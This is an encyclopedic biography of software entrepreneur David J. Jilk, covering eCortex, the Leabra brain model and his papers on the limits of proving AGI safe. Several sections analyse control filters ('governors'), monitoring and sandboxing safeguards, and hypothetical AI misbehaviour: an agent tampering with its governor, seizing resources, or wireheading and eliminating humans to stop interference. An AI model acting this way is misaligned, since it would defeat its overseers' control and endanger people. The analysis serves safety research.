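# David J. Jilk: software entrepreneur, eCortex co-founder and writer on AI safety

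## From software companies to brain models and AI safety

David J. Jilk is an American software entrepreneur and writer. He founded or ran several technology companies, including eCortex, which builds neural network models of the brain under licence from the University of Colorado. From 2016 he published papers on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses human intelligence, but Jilk uses the term more narrowly for AI able to sustain an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving themselves or building more intelligent successors without human help.

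Jilk distinguishes sharply between superintelligence and the AI now in use. In an interview with The Colorado Sun, he listed privacy, scams, deepfakes and lost jobs as problems that people can and will manage, much as they have with other technologies, but said superintelligence "can't be managed at all".

### Feld Technologies and the later software firms

Jilk earned a Bachelor of Science in computer science and engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1983, as a senior there, he met Brad Feld, a freshman who later became a venture capitalist. Much of the public record of Jilk's business career comes from Feld's blog and talks. Feld is a close friend, and he or his fund invested in two of Jilk's companies, so his dates and figures are more reliable than his praise. Their first venture together, Martingale Software, had two other founders and, as Feld recalls, failed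 quickly.

Feld Technologies did better. Sources date its start to either 1985 or 1987. In his Stanford talk *Great Entrepreneurs Go Out and Do*, Feld (2011) said he began the firm in 1985, while still an undergraduate, and Jilk joined him as a partner in 1987. That year the two men signed a one-page partnership agreement and, a month later, incorporated the firm for $99. Its entire capital was $10, from ten shares issued at a dollar each.

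In the summer of 1987 they hired about half a dozen people, mostly students. They lost roughly $10,000 in each of the first two months and had no money left to cover a third month of losses. By Feld's account, the firm was profitable from then on. It grew to some twenty people in Boston without outside investment. It wrote custom software for personal computers, chiefly for small and medium-sized companies, when few businesses ran their systems on them. In 1993 a public company, Sage Alerting Systems (later AmeriData Technologies), bought the firm for what Feld calls "a couple of million bucks". Jilk stayed with the buyer only briefly.

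Jilk was involved in two more companies before 2006. His speaker's biography for a 2011 conference on Drupal, the website-building software, describes Wideforce Systems, which he co-founded, as a pioneer of internet crowdsourcing, meaning software that distributes work to many people online. It also lists him as chief executive of Xaffire, which made tools for monitoring the performance of companies' applications and was bought by Quest Software. Feld (2006), in *eCortex*, was blunter, calling Wideforce "unsuccessful" and counting Xaffire among several "salvage operations" that he and Jilk had been through together.

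Jilk founded Standing Cloud in Boulder, Colorado, in 2009 and was its chief executive. Its product let customers install and manage more than 100 applications, such as WordPress and SugarCRM, on rented servers without doing the technical work themselves. According to Xconomy's *Standing Cloud Acquired by SF's AppDirect, Will Remain in Boulder*, Standing Cloud raised $10 million from Avalon Ventures and from Foundry Group, Feld's venture firm. AppDirect, a San Francisco company with a similar product, announced in September 2013 that it had bought the business (AppDirect, 2013). Neither side disclosed the price. Xconomy infers that AppDirect paid at least partly in its own stock, because the deal made it part of Foundry Group's portfolio. A manager at AppDirect said that Standing Cloud's staff, including twelve developers, were much of the attraction.

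### eCortex and O'Reilly's laboratory

eCortex is older than Standing Cloud and outlasted it. Some years before 2006 Jilk began taking classes in cognitive science at the University of Colorado Boulder, where he met Randall O'Reilly, a psychologist who builds computer models of the brain. O'Reilly had written his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996 on a model of learning in the cortex that he named Leabra, and had taught at Colorado since 1997, as his *Curriculum Vitae* records. Jilk was soon more than a student in the audience. The publication list on CCN Lab's *Curriculum Vitae (CV's)* page (the initials stand for Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, the name of O'Reilly's laboratory) includes a 2003 conference paper on how connections between neurons change, with Jilk as first author and O'Reilly as one of his two co-authors.

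Jilk and O'Reilly founded eCortex in 2006 to commercialise the laboratory's research. The first money came from Feld, other friends and a university fund for testing whether its research had commercial uses. When Jilk and O'Reilly profiled the company for a computer science bulletin in December 2009, Jilk was chief executive and O'Reilly was chief technology officer. eCortex held the exclusive commercial licence to Emergent, the program in which the laboratory built its models. Emergent was also open source, so other researchers could use it freely under a public licence.

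O'Reilly and Jilk gave a practical reason for having a company alongside a laboratory. Turning a model into a working application, they argued, takes a wider range of skills and more management than a research group can realistically supply, and it distracts the scientists in the short run. They also thought applications were a good test of the science, since a model either works or does not. The company periodically passed what it learned back to the laboratory.

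Their first product was to be visual object recognition. Feld's 2006 post lists intended uses including luggage scanning, satellite photographs, military targets and factory inspection. He reports a test in which the system learned 100 objects and then recognised them 96% of the time, even when they had moved within the image, shrunk to as little as a tenth of their size or turned slightly. In a harder test, described in the 2009 profile, a simulated robot called "emer" learned 100 categories of object and then named new examples with an average accuracy of 92.8%. eCortex also used the model to distinguish objects floating in variable seas, under a US Navy contract for small businesses. O'Reilly and Jilk call that work highly successful but give no figure. All these results come from the founders or an investor, and they predate 2012, when much larger networks trained on photographs changed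 expectations in the field.

Government research seems to have become eCortex's main business, since Jilk's 2011 biography says the company built brain models for defence and intelligence research programmes. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, was probably one of its customers. Futurati Podcast's *The story of the first AGI* credits Jilk with contributing to cognitive models for IARPA, and O'Reilly's biography at the CCN Lab mentions large projects funded by IARPA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

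The company and the laboratory shared people as well as software. Seth Herd did his doctorate in O'Reilly's laboratory between 1999 and 2005, stayed on as a researcher and later became chief executive of eCortex. The CCN Lab staff page now lists Jilk as "founding CEO". He continued to publish with the group after starting Standing Cloud, with joint papers in 2013 and 2014 on how feedback within the visual system helps it recognise objects. O'Reilly moved to the University of California, Davis, in 2019 and remained eCortex's chief scientist.

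### What a Leabra model computes

Leabra stands for "local, error-driven and associative, biologically realistic algorithm". It is a set of equations for simulated neurons. A Leabra model is a network of these neurons arranged in layers, and its task might be to name the object in a picture, such as a chair.

The calculation starts with a single neuron. It multiplies each signal it receives from many other neurons by the strength (the "weight") of the connection that carries it, and adds up the results. Inhibition from other cells and a steady leak of charge reduce this total. If the resulting voltage is high enough, the neuron sends a signal of its own. This "integrate and fire" scheme is a standard simplification of what real neurons do.

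A picture excites too many neurons in a layer to be informative, so the neurons compete. Under the rule, named "k-winners-take-all" in the software's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, inhibition silences all but a limited number, k, of the most strongly driven neurons. The chair then corresponds to a small pattern of active neurons, each of which also belongs to the patterns for other things. Signals travel in both directions between layers until the network settles, so a tentative identification higher up can sharpen the activity lower down. O'Reilly and Jilk found that these two-way signals made their model much better at recognizing noisy or partly hidden images than models in which signals run only forwards.

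Then the network learns. In the error-driven part of the algorithm it first settles on a guess from the picture alone, say "table". It next receives the correct name, "chair", and settles again. Take a connection from a neuron with activity x to a neuron with activity y. In the classic version of Leabra, the error-driven change in its weight is

Δw = ε(x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻)

where the minus signs mark activity during the guess, the plus signs mark activity with the right answer present, and ε is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If the two neurons are more active together when the answer is right than they were during the guess, the connection strengthens. If they are less active together, it weakens. A correct guess leaves the two products equal, and nothing changes.

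The associative part does not need a right answer to learn from. It strengthens connections between neurons that tend to be active at the same time, so the network learns regularities in its input. Leabra adds this change to the error-driven one in a fixed proportion. Both depend only on activity at the two ends of a connection, which is what "local" means in the name. This makes the scheme more biologically plausible than methods that send a separate error signal back through the whole network.

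All of this describes generic brain tissue. To model a particular region, O'Reilly's group wires the neurons as anatomists find them there and checks whether the model learns and behaves as people or animals do. The 2009 profile gives the example of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that stores the events of daily life. Early models showed that the hippocampus needs to keep similar events apart, while the cortex needs to blend them to extract general knowledge. One network cannot do both well, which gives a computational reason for the brain to have a separate structure for storing events. Another group of models covers the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, which let a person hold on to a goal and resist habit. In these models the basal ganglia act rather like a gate, controlling when the contents of working memory change, and the gate is trained by dopamine, a chemical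 that tracks reward. Jilk's later writing on safety concerns machines with a motivational system of this general kind.

### Joining Leabra to ACT-R

A network that recognises chairs is still far from being able to do algebra. Psychologists modelled that kind of task with ACT-R, a program that John Anderson and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon. ACT-R works largely with symbols, storing facts and applying rules of the form "if this is the goal and that is the situation, do this". Numerical values attached to the facts and rules determine which fact it retrieves and which rule it applies. Researchers had used it to simulate people solving equations, flying aircraft and controlling air traffic.

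At about the time they founded eCortex, O'Reilly and Jilk began working with the ACT-R group to combine ACT-R with Leabra. Jilk, Lebiere, O'Reilly and Anderson (2008) presented the result in *SAL*, short for "synthesis of ACT-R and Leabra". One reason for combining the systems was that they had started from very different points and arrived at a similar picture of how the mind fits together, especially in the role they gave to the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia and learning from reward. The other reason was epistemological pluralism, the view, defended in *SAL*, that no model at a single level of abstraction can capture the richness of behaviour, so a science of the mind should work at several levels and connect them.

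In one version of SAL, ACT-R directed the task and a Leabra network handled vision. The two worked together but remained largely separate, and according to the 2009 profile, more thoroughly blended models were still in progress. The aim was to combine Leabra's fine-grained learning with ACT-R's ability to plan and carry out a long task. O'Reilly's group also continued to work on Leabra on its own as an account of the whole mind. In *The Leabra Cognitive Architecture*, O'Reilly, Hazy and Herd (2017) set out twenty principles behind it and argued that one architecture should cumulatively simulate a wide range of data at many levels.

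### The move to AI safety

Jilk's work on safety began as a collaboration with Herd. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, opened what it describes as the first peer-reviewed grants programme for keeping AI safe and beneficial. The first round was $6.5 million for 37 researchers, according to the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page. One of them was Herd, at the University of Colorado. The institute's page for the project, *Stability of Neuromorphic Motivational Systems*, lists him as primary investigator, with a recommended award of $98,400, a little over half the average.

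"Neuromorphic" in the grant's title refers to AI that imitates the essential computations of the human brain, not to brain-like computer chips. The proposal was based on the idea that neuroscience already offers a rough blueprint of how the brain directs behaviour, through innate motivations and learned goals, and that engineers might well follow it on the way to AGI. Herd proposed to run a model of such a system in a very simple environment and watch for two kinds of change as it learned. Motivational drift would be a change in the motivations it was originally built and trained to have. Representational drift would be a change in its perceptions and concepts, which could matter even if its motivations stayed the same, because its goals are defined by those concepts.

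Jilk (2016) thanks the institute for grant 2015-144585 in the acknowledgements of *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, a paper arguing that nobody can prove an AGI safe. He received the grant "through an affiliation with Theiss Research", an organisation in La Jolla, California. He also thanks Herd for many discussions. The institute's page on Herd's project does not list that grant number, but a progress report by Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Seth Herd*, credits the project's first year of work on the risks of brain-style AI to "Herd and Jilk".

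Work in that first year was mostly theoretical, while the underlying model was being developed for other purposes. According to Kumar, Herd and Jilk concluded that the mammalian motivational system is a plausible basis for AGI because scientists understand it fairly well. They also noted that most safety research assumed a machine that maximises a goal, whereas mammals work very differently. They then published two works with O'Reilly and the psychologist Stephen Read. Jilk was first author of a 2017 paper on reasoning about brain-like AGI in human terms, and Herd was first author of a 2018 book chapter on how the goals of intelligent agents change.

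Jilk's formal position at eCortex in these years is not entirely clear. The 2016 paper describes him as a minority shareholder and occasional consultant, while a 2017 paper gives eCortex as his affiliation. Both could be accurate, since a consultant may give the company's name on a paper. He was writing about the safety of brain-like AI while owning part of a firm that builds brain models, and he disclosed the shareholding himself.

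### The Entrepreneur's Weekly Nietzsche

Jilk also returned to the subject of business, writing *The Entrepreneur's Weekly Nietzsche: A Book for Disruptors* with Feld. They began the book in 2013, after Jilk read out a line by the nineteenth-century philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche and asked whether it sounded like an entrepreneur. They published it in May 2021. It has 52 chapters, one for each week of the year, in five parts on strategy, culture, free spirits, leadership and tactics. Each chapter opens with a passage from Nietzsche, restates it in modern English and applies it to running a company. About two-thirds of the chapters add a story by or about a real founder.

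Jilk told the podcast Follow Your Different that he and Feld disliked most business books, which in his view spread a few important points over 200 pages. He also argued, against much business advice, that founders who want to create something truly disruptive need a vision of the world after they have succeeded, and that they have to hold it with no evidence that the world will go along, which takes being "a little bit crazy". The chapter on obsession adds that founders should not let their belief in a vision depend on whether they can explain it to other people. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, wrote the foreword, and the Colorado Poets Center lists the book as a finalist for the 2022 Colorado Book Award for General Nonfiction.

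## Why he held that the safety of AGI cannot be proved

In his 2016 paper, Jilk objected to the "language of certainty" that other writers used about the safety of AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the words "guarantee" and "ensure" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, called in 2008 for the "exact application of an exact art". Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark used "ensure" and "prove" in their 2015 list of research priorities. Tegmark is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, whose grant supported Jilk's paper.

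The 2015 list recommended work on verification and validation, two terms from software engineering. Verification means showing that a system obeys its stated rules of action, and validation means showing that those rules lead to the outcomes people want. Jilk assumed for the sake of argument that everyone agrees on which outcomes are good. He argued that verification is still limited by what can be computed, and validation by human ignorance of how the world will respond.

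### Good and bad histories

Jilk adapted his model of an agent from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In each cycle the agent acts and then receives a percept, the next input from its sensors. A history is the record of actions and percepts up to some point. The agent's policy is the program that uses the history so far to choose the next action.

A set, G, of Good histories represents the rules of conduct, and every history outside G is Bad. Because G contains whole histories, the rules can take account of context. For example, opening a valve may be Good after one series of percepts and Bad after another.

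Jilk put two conditions on G. It must be non-trivial, so that at least one history is Good and at least one is Bad. It must also be viable, which is meant to ensure that the agent always has a Good option. Write h·a·p for a history h followed by an action a and a percept p. G is viable if the empty history is in G and

for every h in G and every p, there is an a such that h·a·p is in G.

An agent passes verification if, after every Good history, the action it picks keeps the history Good whatever percept follows. Jilk's theorem is that no program can always determine correctly, given an agent's policy, whether the agent passes.

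Jilk derived this from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. To show that always acting well is such a property, he constructed one policy that always acts well and another that at some point does not. He called his result "unsurprising" and noted that Yudkowsky had already mentioned its essence without proof. He wanted to make its scope explicit.

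A toy agent with two actions, wait and press, illustrates the difficulty. Its one rule is never to press twice in a row. The rule is non-trivial, because two presses in a row break it, and viable, because the agent can always wait. The agent contains some other program, M. At step k, the agent runs M from the beginning for k steps. It waits if M has not halted by then, and presses at every step once M has halted.

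If M never halts, the agent waits forever and is safe. If M halts after 5,000 steps, the agent presses at steps 5,000 and 5,001 and breaks the rule. Watching it behave well for the first 4,999 steps would not show whether it is safe. Anyone who can judge the agent safe therefore knows that M never halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether M halts for every M. If M searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, for instance, certifying the agent would amount to proving Goldbach's conjecture.

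### A filter on actions

Jilk also described a way of making such an agent safe without analysing it. He called it a "deontological governor", after a similar device the roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed for military robots. The governor is a filter between the agent and its motors or other outputs. It receives the history and the agent's proposed action, and it passes the action on only if the result is Good; otherwise it substitutes an action whose result is Good.

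For the toy agent, the governor only has to remember the last action and replace any second consecutive press with a wait. If M halts, the agent will then alternate between pressing and waiting. It obeys the rule whether or not M ever halts, so the engineers don't need to find out whether it does. This does not contradict the theorem, which rules out a test that works for every agent. Here the engineers prove something about a short filter and confirm that they have installed it properly.

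Jilk thought a governor would take much less work than a proof about the whole agent, because the governor can stay the same while the agent inside learns or its programmers rewrite it. But each design needs its own governor, and changing the sensors or outputs means changing the rules. A program must be able to decide whether a history is Good, and rules simple enough for that may exclude some good behaviour along with the bad. The rules must also stop the agent from tampering with the governor.

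An agent that can build other agents is harder still to govern. Its rules would have to permit only successors that always act well, and whether an agent will always act well is undecidable. Jilk considered requiring every successor to carry the same governor, but that would limit successors to the same inputs and outputs, and he was not sure that a program could recognise whether the governor had been installed correctly. Successors that cannot verify their own purposes later became more important in his thinking.

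### A gap in the proof

The theorem is not quite true as Jilk stated it. The agent acts before the next percept arrives, so a safe action has to be Good whatever that percept turns out to be. Viability requires only that there be a Good action for each possible percept, and these actions can differ. In his proof, Jilk nevertheless chooses one action that is Good for every percept and cites viability as the justification.

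A guessing game shows the difference. The agent must call heads or tails before a coin lands, and a history is Good only if every call matches the coin. This G is non-trivial, and it is viable by Jilk's definition because for each way the coin can fall, there is a call that matches it. Yet no policy can guarantee compliance. Whether a given agent always acts well is therefore easy to compute, since the answer is always "no". A governor would not help either, because no action it could substitute is guaranteed to be safe.

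Three further conditions are enough to repair the theorem, although Jilk's paper does not combine them in this way:

- The last percept makes no difference to whether a history is Good. Jilk defined this condition, which he called "consequence-independent", but left it out of the theorem.
- G is decidable, meaning that a program can tell whether any given history is Good. Jilk raised this only later, when he discussed how to write the rules.
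- The agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts.

Under these conditions, a program can find a safe action after any Good history by trying each action with any one percept, so a computable safe policy exists. An unsafe policy also exists, because an agent that has followed a shortest Bad history up to its last action can then choose that action. Since some policies have the property and others don't, Rice's theorem applies. The rule against pressing twice meets all three conditions.

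The repaired theorem covers programs that may freeze without choosing any action. If engineers know that every agent they test will act on time, they can check a rule that concerns only the first action by running the agent once. Compliance remains undecidable for rules that an agent can break at any stage, however late, as the toy agent can.

None of this weakens Jilk's argument much. He meant verification to apply only to actions and left their consequences to validation, so he did not have in mind rules that depend on the next percept.

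### From good actions to good outcomes

A governor can ensure only that the agent's outputs obey the rules. Jilk thought it impossible to guarantee validation, which means establishing that the rules themselves are good. For an agent in the physical world, the rules apply to signals, such as a current sent to a motor after a certain pattern of light. Choosing the right rules requires knowing what each combination of signals will do to the world.

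Physicists do not have a complete model of the world, and chaotic effects limit prediction even where they know the laws. An AGI would also deal with people, whose behaviour is much harder to model. Jilk contrasted this with microprocessor design, which engineers verify with great care, though that verification does not ensure that buyers will use the chip only to build good AI.

Jilk argued that limiting what an agent can do, which would make its effects easier to predict, also makes it much less likely to be general. He added that no one can draw a sharp line between limits that guarantee good outcomes and limits that don't, because that would require the same knowledge of consequences.

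Designers can avoid the undecidable question by building only agents with a governor, but they cannot avoid having an incomplete model of the world. The part of the paper about incomplete models contains no theorem.

Some researchers had tried to make the problem manageable by dividing the agent into layers. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster put high-level decisions in a symbolic reasoning module that software can verify, and left perception and movement to other components. Jilk called an agent inside an agent an "agentic homunculus" and illustrated the danger with an extreme case. Suppose the inner agent has only two outputs, one for choosing a good action and one for choosing a bad action, and its programmers build it always to choose the good one. They can easily prove that its intentions are good, but what the machine does depends on everything outside the homunculus, and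 the proof covers none of that.

The module that Fisher and his colleagues designed has a real function, so a proof about it is meaningful, but Jilk argued that the proof covers intentions and not actions. His example was the rule "never kill a human", and he granted that the machine can recognise humans. Its designers could list methods of killing, but no list will be complete, and an agent that gains by a death will find a method not on it. If they forbid it to "be the cause of a human's death", they have to define "cause", which raises unsettled questions of responsibility and risk.

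Engineers often establish safety without predicting everything. They can show that a bridge will stand by calculating the worst load it will bear and adding a margin. That method works when the threats are known and do not adapt to the calculation. Jilk's argument is strongest for an AGI that searches for ways around a rule, because that threat does adapt. It is weaker for a machine with a narrow task in a controlled setting, where he accepted that layered verification can be useful.

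### Designing a system that can be proved safe

The best reply to the theorem is that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can choose a design that they are able to prove safe. Yudkowsky had pointed to microprocessors as a precedent. Russell later made the same point in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes at length in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Russell wrote that if the task were to control a finished machine that nobody understood, and that "might as well have arrived from outer space", the prospects would be roughly nil, but that fortunately this is not the task.

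Jilk accepted that his theorem leaves room for a proof about one particular agent. An agent that never does anything, for example, is easy to prove harmless. He objected to the labour involved, because programmers would need a new proof every time they changed the code. For a system that learns, the proof would also have to cover every series of percepts it might learn from. Chip designers can produce such proofs because they have built chips before and work from stable specifications, but nobody had built a general intelligence, so its design would keep changing. Jilk allowed that a breakthrough in methods of proving theorems about software could change this.

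His argument about the labour of proof has held up least well. AI systems now write long, difficult proofs in languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step, far faster than people can, so it is no longer absurd to demand a new proof for each version of a program. But someone still has to state what the proof should establish. The leading AI systems are neural networks whose behaviour depends on vast numbers of learned weights, and no one knows how to write "does not deceive its users" as a property of those weights. Faster proofs do not help with validation either, because a proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification but cannot compare the specification with the world.

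Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, instead accepts that Russell and Yudkowsky are right in theory but doubts that the first AGI will come from people who design for safety. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference may draw more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100. Even assuming that safety researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, he puts the chance that one of them builds the first AGI at about 9%. In the other 91% of cases, humanity would face an "arbitrary" AI, and Rice's theorem would apply.

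Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build what. The last step is also mistaken, because Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that works on all programs. It does not imply that any particular program cannot be analyzed, even one whose makers never thought about safety. Such a program may well be hard to verify, but the reasons would be its size and opacity.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the computability argument to systems that rewrite themselves. He applies Rice's theorem to alignment and then to the property of staying safe after a modification. He proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next version will keep the safety property. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can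 have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

The conclusion is broader than the proof supports, because the theorem assumes a method of self-modification that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A machine that can rewrite everything except a fixed governor does not meet that assumption. The toy agent could replace M any number of times and would still never press twice in a row. Gumbau Mezquita would regard the fixed governor as a loss of generality, and Jilk's worries about tampering and successors show that the loss may be serious. But a fixed governor does not stop the agent's behaviour from changing.

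The finite memory of real computers raises another difficulty for both men, because undecidability results concern idealised machines with unlimited memory. Gumbau Mezquita reports a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AGI to finite programs that are certain to halt, which an exhaustive search could check. He grants that this works in principle for one fixed system, but replies that the search can be too long to finish, as it would be for chess, and that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite configurations. The first reply matters more in practice, because an engineer needs to check only the particular machine being built, and the obstacle to that is the length of the search.

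### Evidence in place of proof

Jilk concluded that nobody can be certain an AGI will be safe and that people should stop writing as if they could. He wrote that careful design can improve the odds, but that "to a significant extent we will simply have to take our chances".

Jilk's opponents may never have thought certainty was possible. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that nobody should take terms like "provable safety" to mean a 100% guarantee, because the formal reasoning might contain errors. Yampolskiy quotes the passage just before he cites Jilk. On this evidence, Jilk's criticism of the field's terminology was fair, but his case against its considered views was weaker.

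Yampolskiy uses Jilk's paper to support a more pessimistic view. He cites it, among impossibility results from many fields, as evidence that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He then argues that merely safer AI is not enough, since with humanity's survival at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". Jilk instead concluded from the same limits that comparing every design with perfect safety distracts people from the risks they can reduce. The theorem fits Jilk's reading better, because the absence of a proof does not show how likely a failure is, and a small chance of disaster is better than a large one.

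AI companies now base their safety arguments on evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration.

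OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes combining model alignment, sandboxing, monitoring and safeguards that block dangerous behaviour. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on the document, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The company acknowledges that during research it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

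The blocking safeguards do a similar job to Jilk's governor, but they have no formal set of Good histories to enforce. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. This reason is closer to Jilk's doubts about validation than to his theorem.

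## The case for reasoning about brain-like AI in human terms

If nobody can prove an AGI safe, engineers need another basis for predicting what it will do. Jilk thought that for an AGI that imitates the brain, they could use what people already know about each other. He made this case with Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017). They argued that reasoning about such a machine in human terms is appropriate and even crucial, although safety researchers often warn against anthropomorphism, or attributing human thoughts and feelings to things that are not human.

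### Which machines the argument covers

The engineers of a neuromorphic AGI would work out what the cortex, the basal ganglia and other regions compute, as O'Reilly's laboratory does with Leabra, and build a machine that computes the same things, rather than copy a particular person's brain. The co-authors use the term broadly. In a note to their paper, they describe as neuromorphic the deep learning methods of Google DeepMind, which Nick Bostrom then considered the leader in the race to AGI.

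The argument depends on the AI sharing mechanisms with people. If a machine learns from reward and forms concepts the way a person does, then observations of people are evidence about the machine. A chess program, by contrast, may choose the same move as a grandmaster for quite different reasons, so knowing how grandmasters play when tired or angry doesn't help predict what the program will do.

Bostrom had offered similar reasons for whole brain emulation, the simulation of a brain in biophysical detail. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises his reasons as being that people have long experience of reasoning about humans, and that an emulation should inherit human motivations and values. But it adds that this experience may be a poor guide to a simulation running much faster than any human.

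A further problem with neuromorphic AGI is that it includes only the parts of the brain that its designers understood and thought essential. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, objected that a near-copy of a brain may lack the brain's safeguards. The gaps are also unlikely to be random. Engineers test for ability, so they will soon notice if they have left out something the machine needs in order to think, but they could easily overlook the absence of something that would have made it kind.

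Some critics considered brain-like AI more dangerous than other designs because its workings would be hard to verify. According to Everitt and colleagues, Jilk and his co-authors replied that proof is hard for any AGI, and that with a brain-like one, engineers could at least draw on extensive knowledge of human drives and use a human-like training programme. The first point follows from Jilk's 2016 paper on the limits of proof, but it establishes little on its own, since two designs can both be impossible to verify and still differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The reply therefore depends mostly on the knowledge of human drives.

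### Drives that come before concepts

A basic drive is a built-in motivation, such as curiosity or the wish for company, that shapes learning before the learner has any concepts. Newborns, for instance, cannot yet have any idea what a person is, but a 1996 study cited in the paper found that they prefer to look at faces. This preference gives them a lot of practice with expressions and speech. The same four co-authors made the general point in a later book chapter that an agent with finite resources is unlikely to learn much if it acts and thinks at random (Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, 2018).

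This challenges the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012. According to the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. But if a mind needs certain drives to become intelligent, some combinations of intelligence and goals may be impossible, at least for a machine that develops as a brain does. Jilk and his co-authors suggested that the necessary drives may include ones that promote social interaction, and that these could also steer the machine towards outcomes that are good for people.

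How much this rules out depends on which drives are necessary. Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, distinguishes three kinds in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. Some drives, such as curiosity, are plausibly essential for general intelligence. Others, such as a drive to be kind to one's friends, are part of human nature but perhaps not essential. A programmer could also choose drives that no human has. Even if general intelligence requires curiosity, that barely limits a machine's goals, because a curious machine can also be cruel.

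The friendly conclusion therefore holds only if social drives are as necessary as curiosity. A child does need other people in order to learn to talk. But wanting company is different from wanting others to do well, and a con artist may be very sociable. Language models have also learned to converse and reason without anyone giving them a drive for company. They did depend on human social life, but only as the source of the text they learned from.

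Some of the drives that intelligence requires may be unfriendly. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, agrees with Jilk and his co-authors that a generally intelligent agent needs drives of its own. Minai considers self-preservation the root of these drives and lists dominance-seeking among those that develop from it.

The orthogonality thesis mostly still holds, since it concerns which minds are possible. The argument from basic drives is better read as a claim about which minds are likely if engineers follow the brain's design closely.

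### A reward that levels off

Many human rewards satiate. Food, for example, is worth much less to someone who has just eaten. Jilk and his co-authors saw this as a protection against the single-mindedness of the paperclip machine.

Suppose one machine receives a reward of n for making n paperclips. A second machine receives n/(n + 100), which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. Each can follow a modest plan that is sure to make 1,000 paperclips, or it can try to seize the world's steel. The attempt has a one-in-ten chance of producing a million paperclips and otherwise produces none.

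| Reward for n paperclips | Expected reward, modest plan | Expected reward, seizing the steel |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| n/(n + 100) | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Only the first machine tries to seize the steel. The difference grows if both machines are also rewarded for company, with a reward that can never exceed 1. Once the second machine has 1,000 paperclips, all further paperclips together can add only 0.09, so it has good reason to seek company instead. To the first machine, one more paperclip is worth as much as all the company it could ever have. A single unlimited reward can outweigh all the others, so a designer who relies on satiation has to make every reward level off.

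Even then, satiation makes the machine less greedy without making it care about anyone. If success were certain, the second machine would also seize the steel for the extra 0.09, unless another motive held it back. The protection comes largely from the risk of failure, so it is weakest for the most capable machines. Satiation also wears off in animals, and a machine that expects to be hungry again has a reason to secure its supplies.

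### Upbringing and changing goals

Social drives depend on experience, and Jilk and his co-authors hoped that an AGI could grow up among people who treated it well and set it a good example. They drew on research about children, including John Bowlby's theory of attachment and a 1961 experiment by Albert Bandura and two colleagues. In the experiment, children who had watched an adult attack an inflatable doll tended to attack it themselves, so children copy bad examples as well as good ones.

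An upbringing that works for children also may not work for a machine. Byrnes (2026) points out in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that human social instincts have always operated in a human body and culture, at human speed. The same drives may produce different behaviour under other conditions.

A well-raised machine would keep learning, and its goals could change as it learned. The 2018 chapter discusses this danger much more frankly than the 2017 paper's hopeful proposals would suggest. People tend to find anything that regularly predicts a reward rewarding in itself, which is how they learn to value money. Herd and colleagues call this flexibility "inherently dangerous" and observe that people take up redecorating and stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry. A machine built the same way would be prone to the motivational drift that Herd had proposed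 to study.

Fixing the goals in the code, the obvious remedy, makes representational drift more dangerous, because the machine may reinterpret a fixed goal as its concepts change. A machine built to make people happy might start with conventional methods and later conclude that forcibly giving them heroin would work better. The human system offers some protection. A Christian who loses their faith often still believes in helping the poor, because helping has become rewarding in itself and no longer depends on the belief that first justified it.

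A machine that learns from reward can also go wrong by tampering with its own reward system, which is known as wireheading. The chapter compares this to a euphoric drug with no real drawbacks except that the user stops pursuing anything else. A machine in that state would be dangerous because it would want to stay there, and the only sure way to prevent humans from interfering would be to eliminate them. Engineers could have the machine judge each action by how well the predicted result serves its present goals, which would lead it to reject the tampering. But this calculation is slow, and a rival that used quicker methods would have an advantage.

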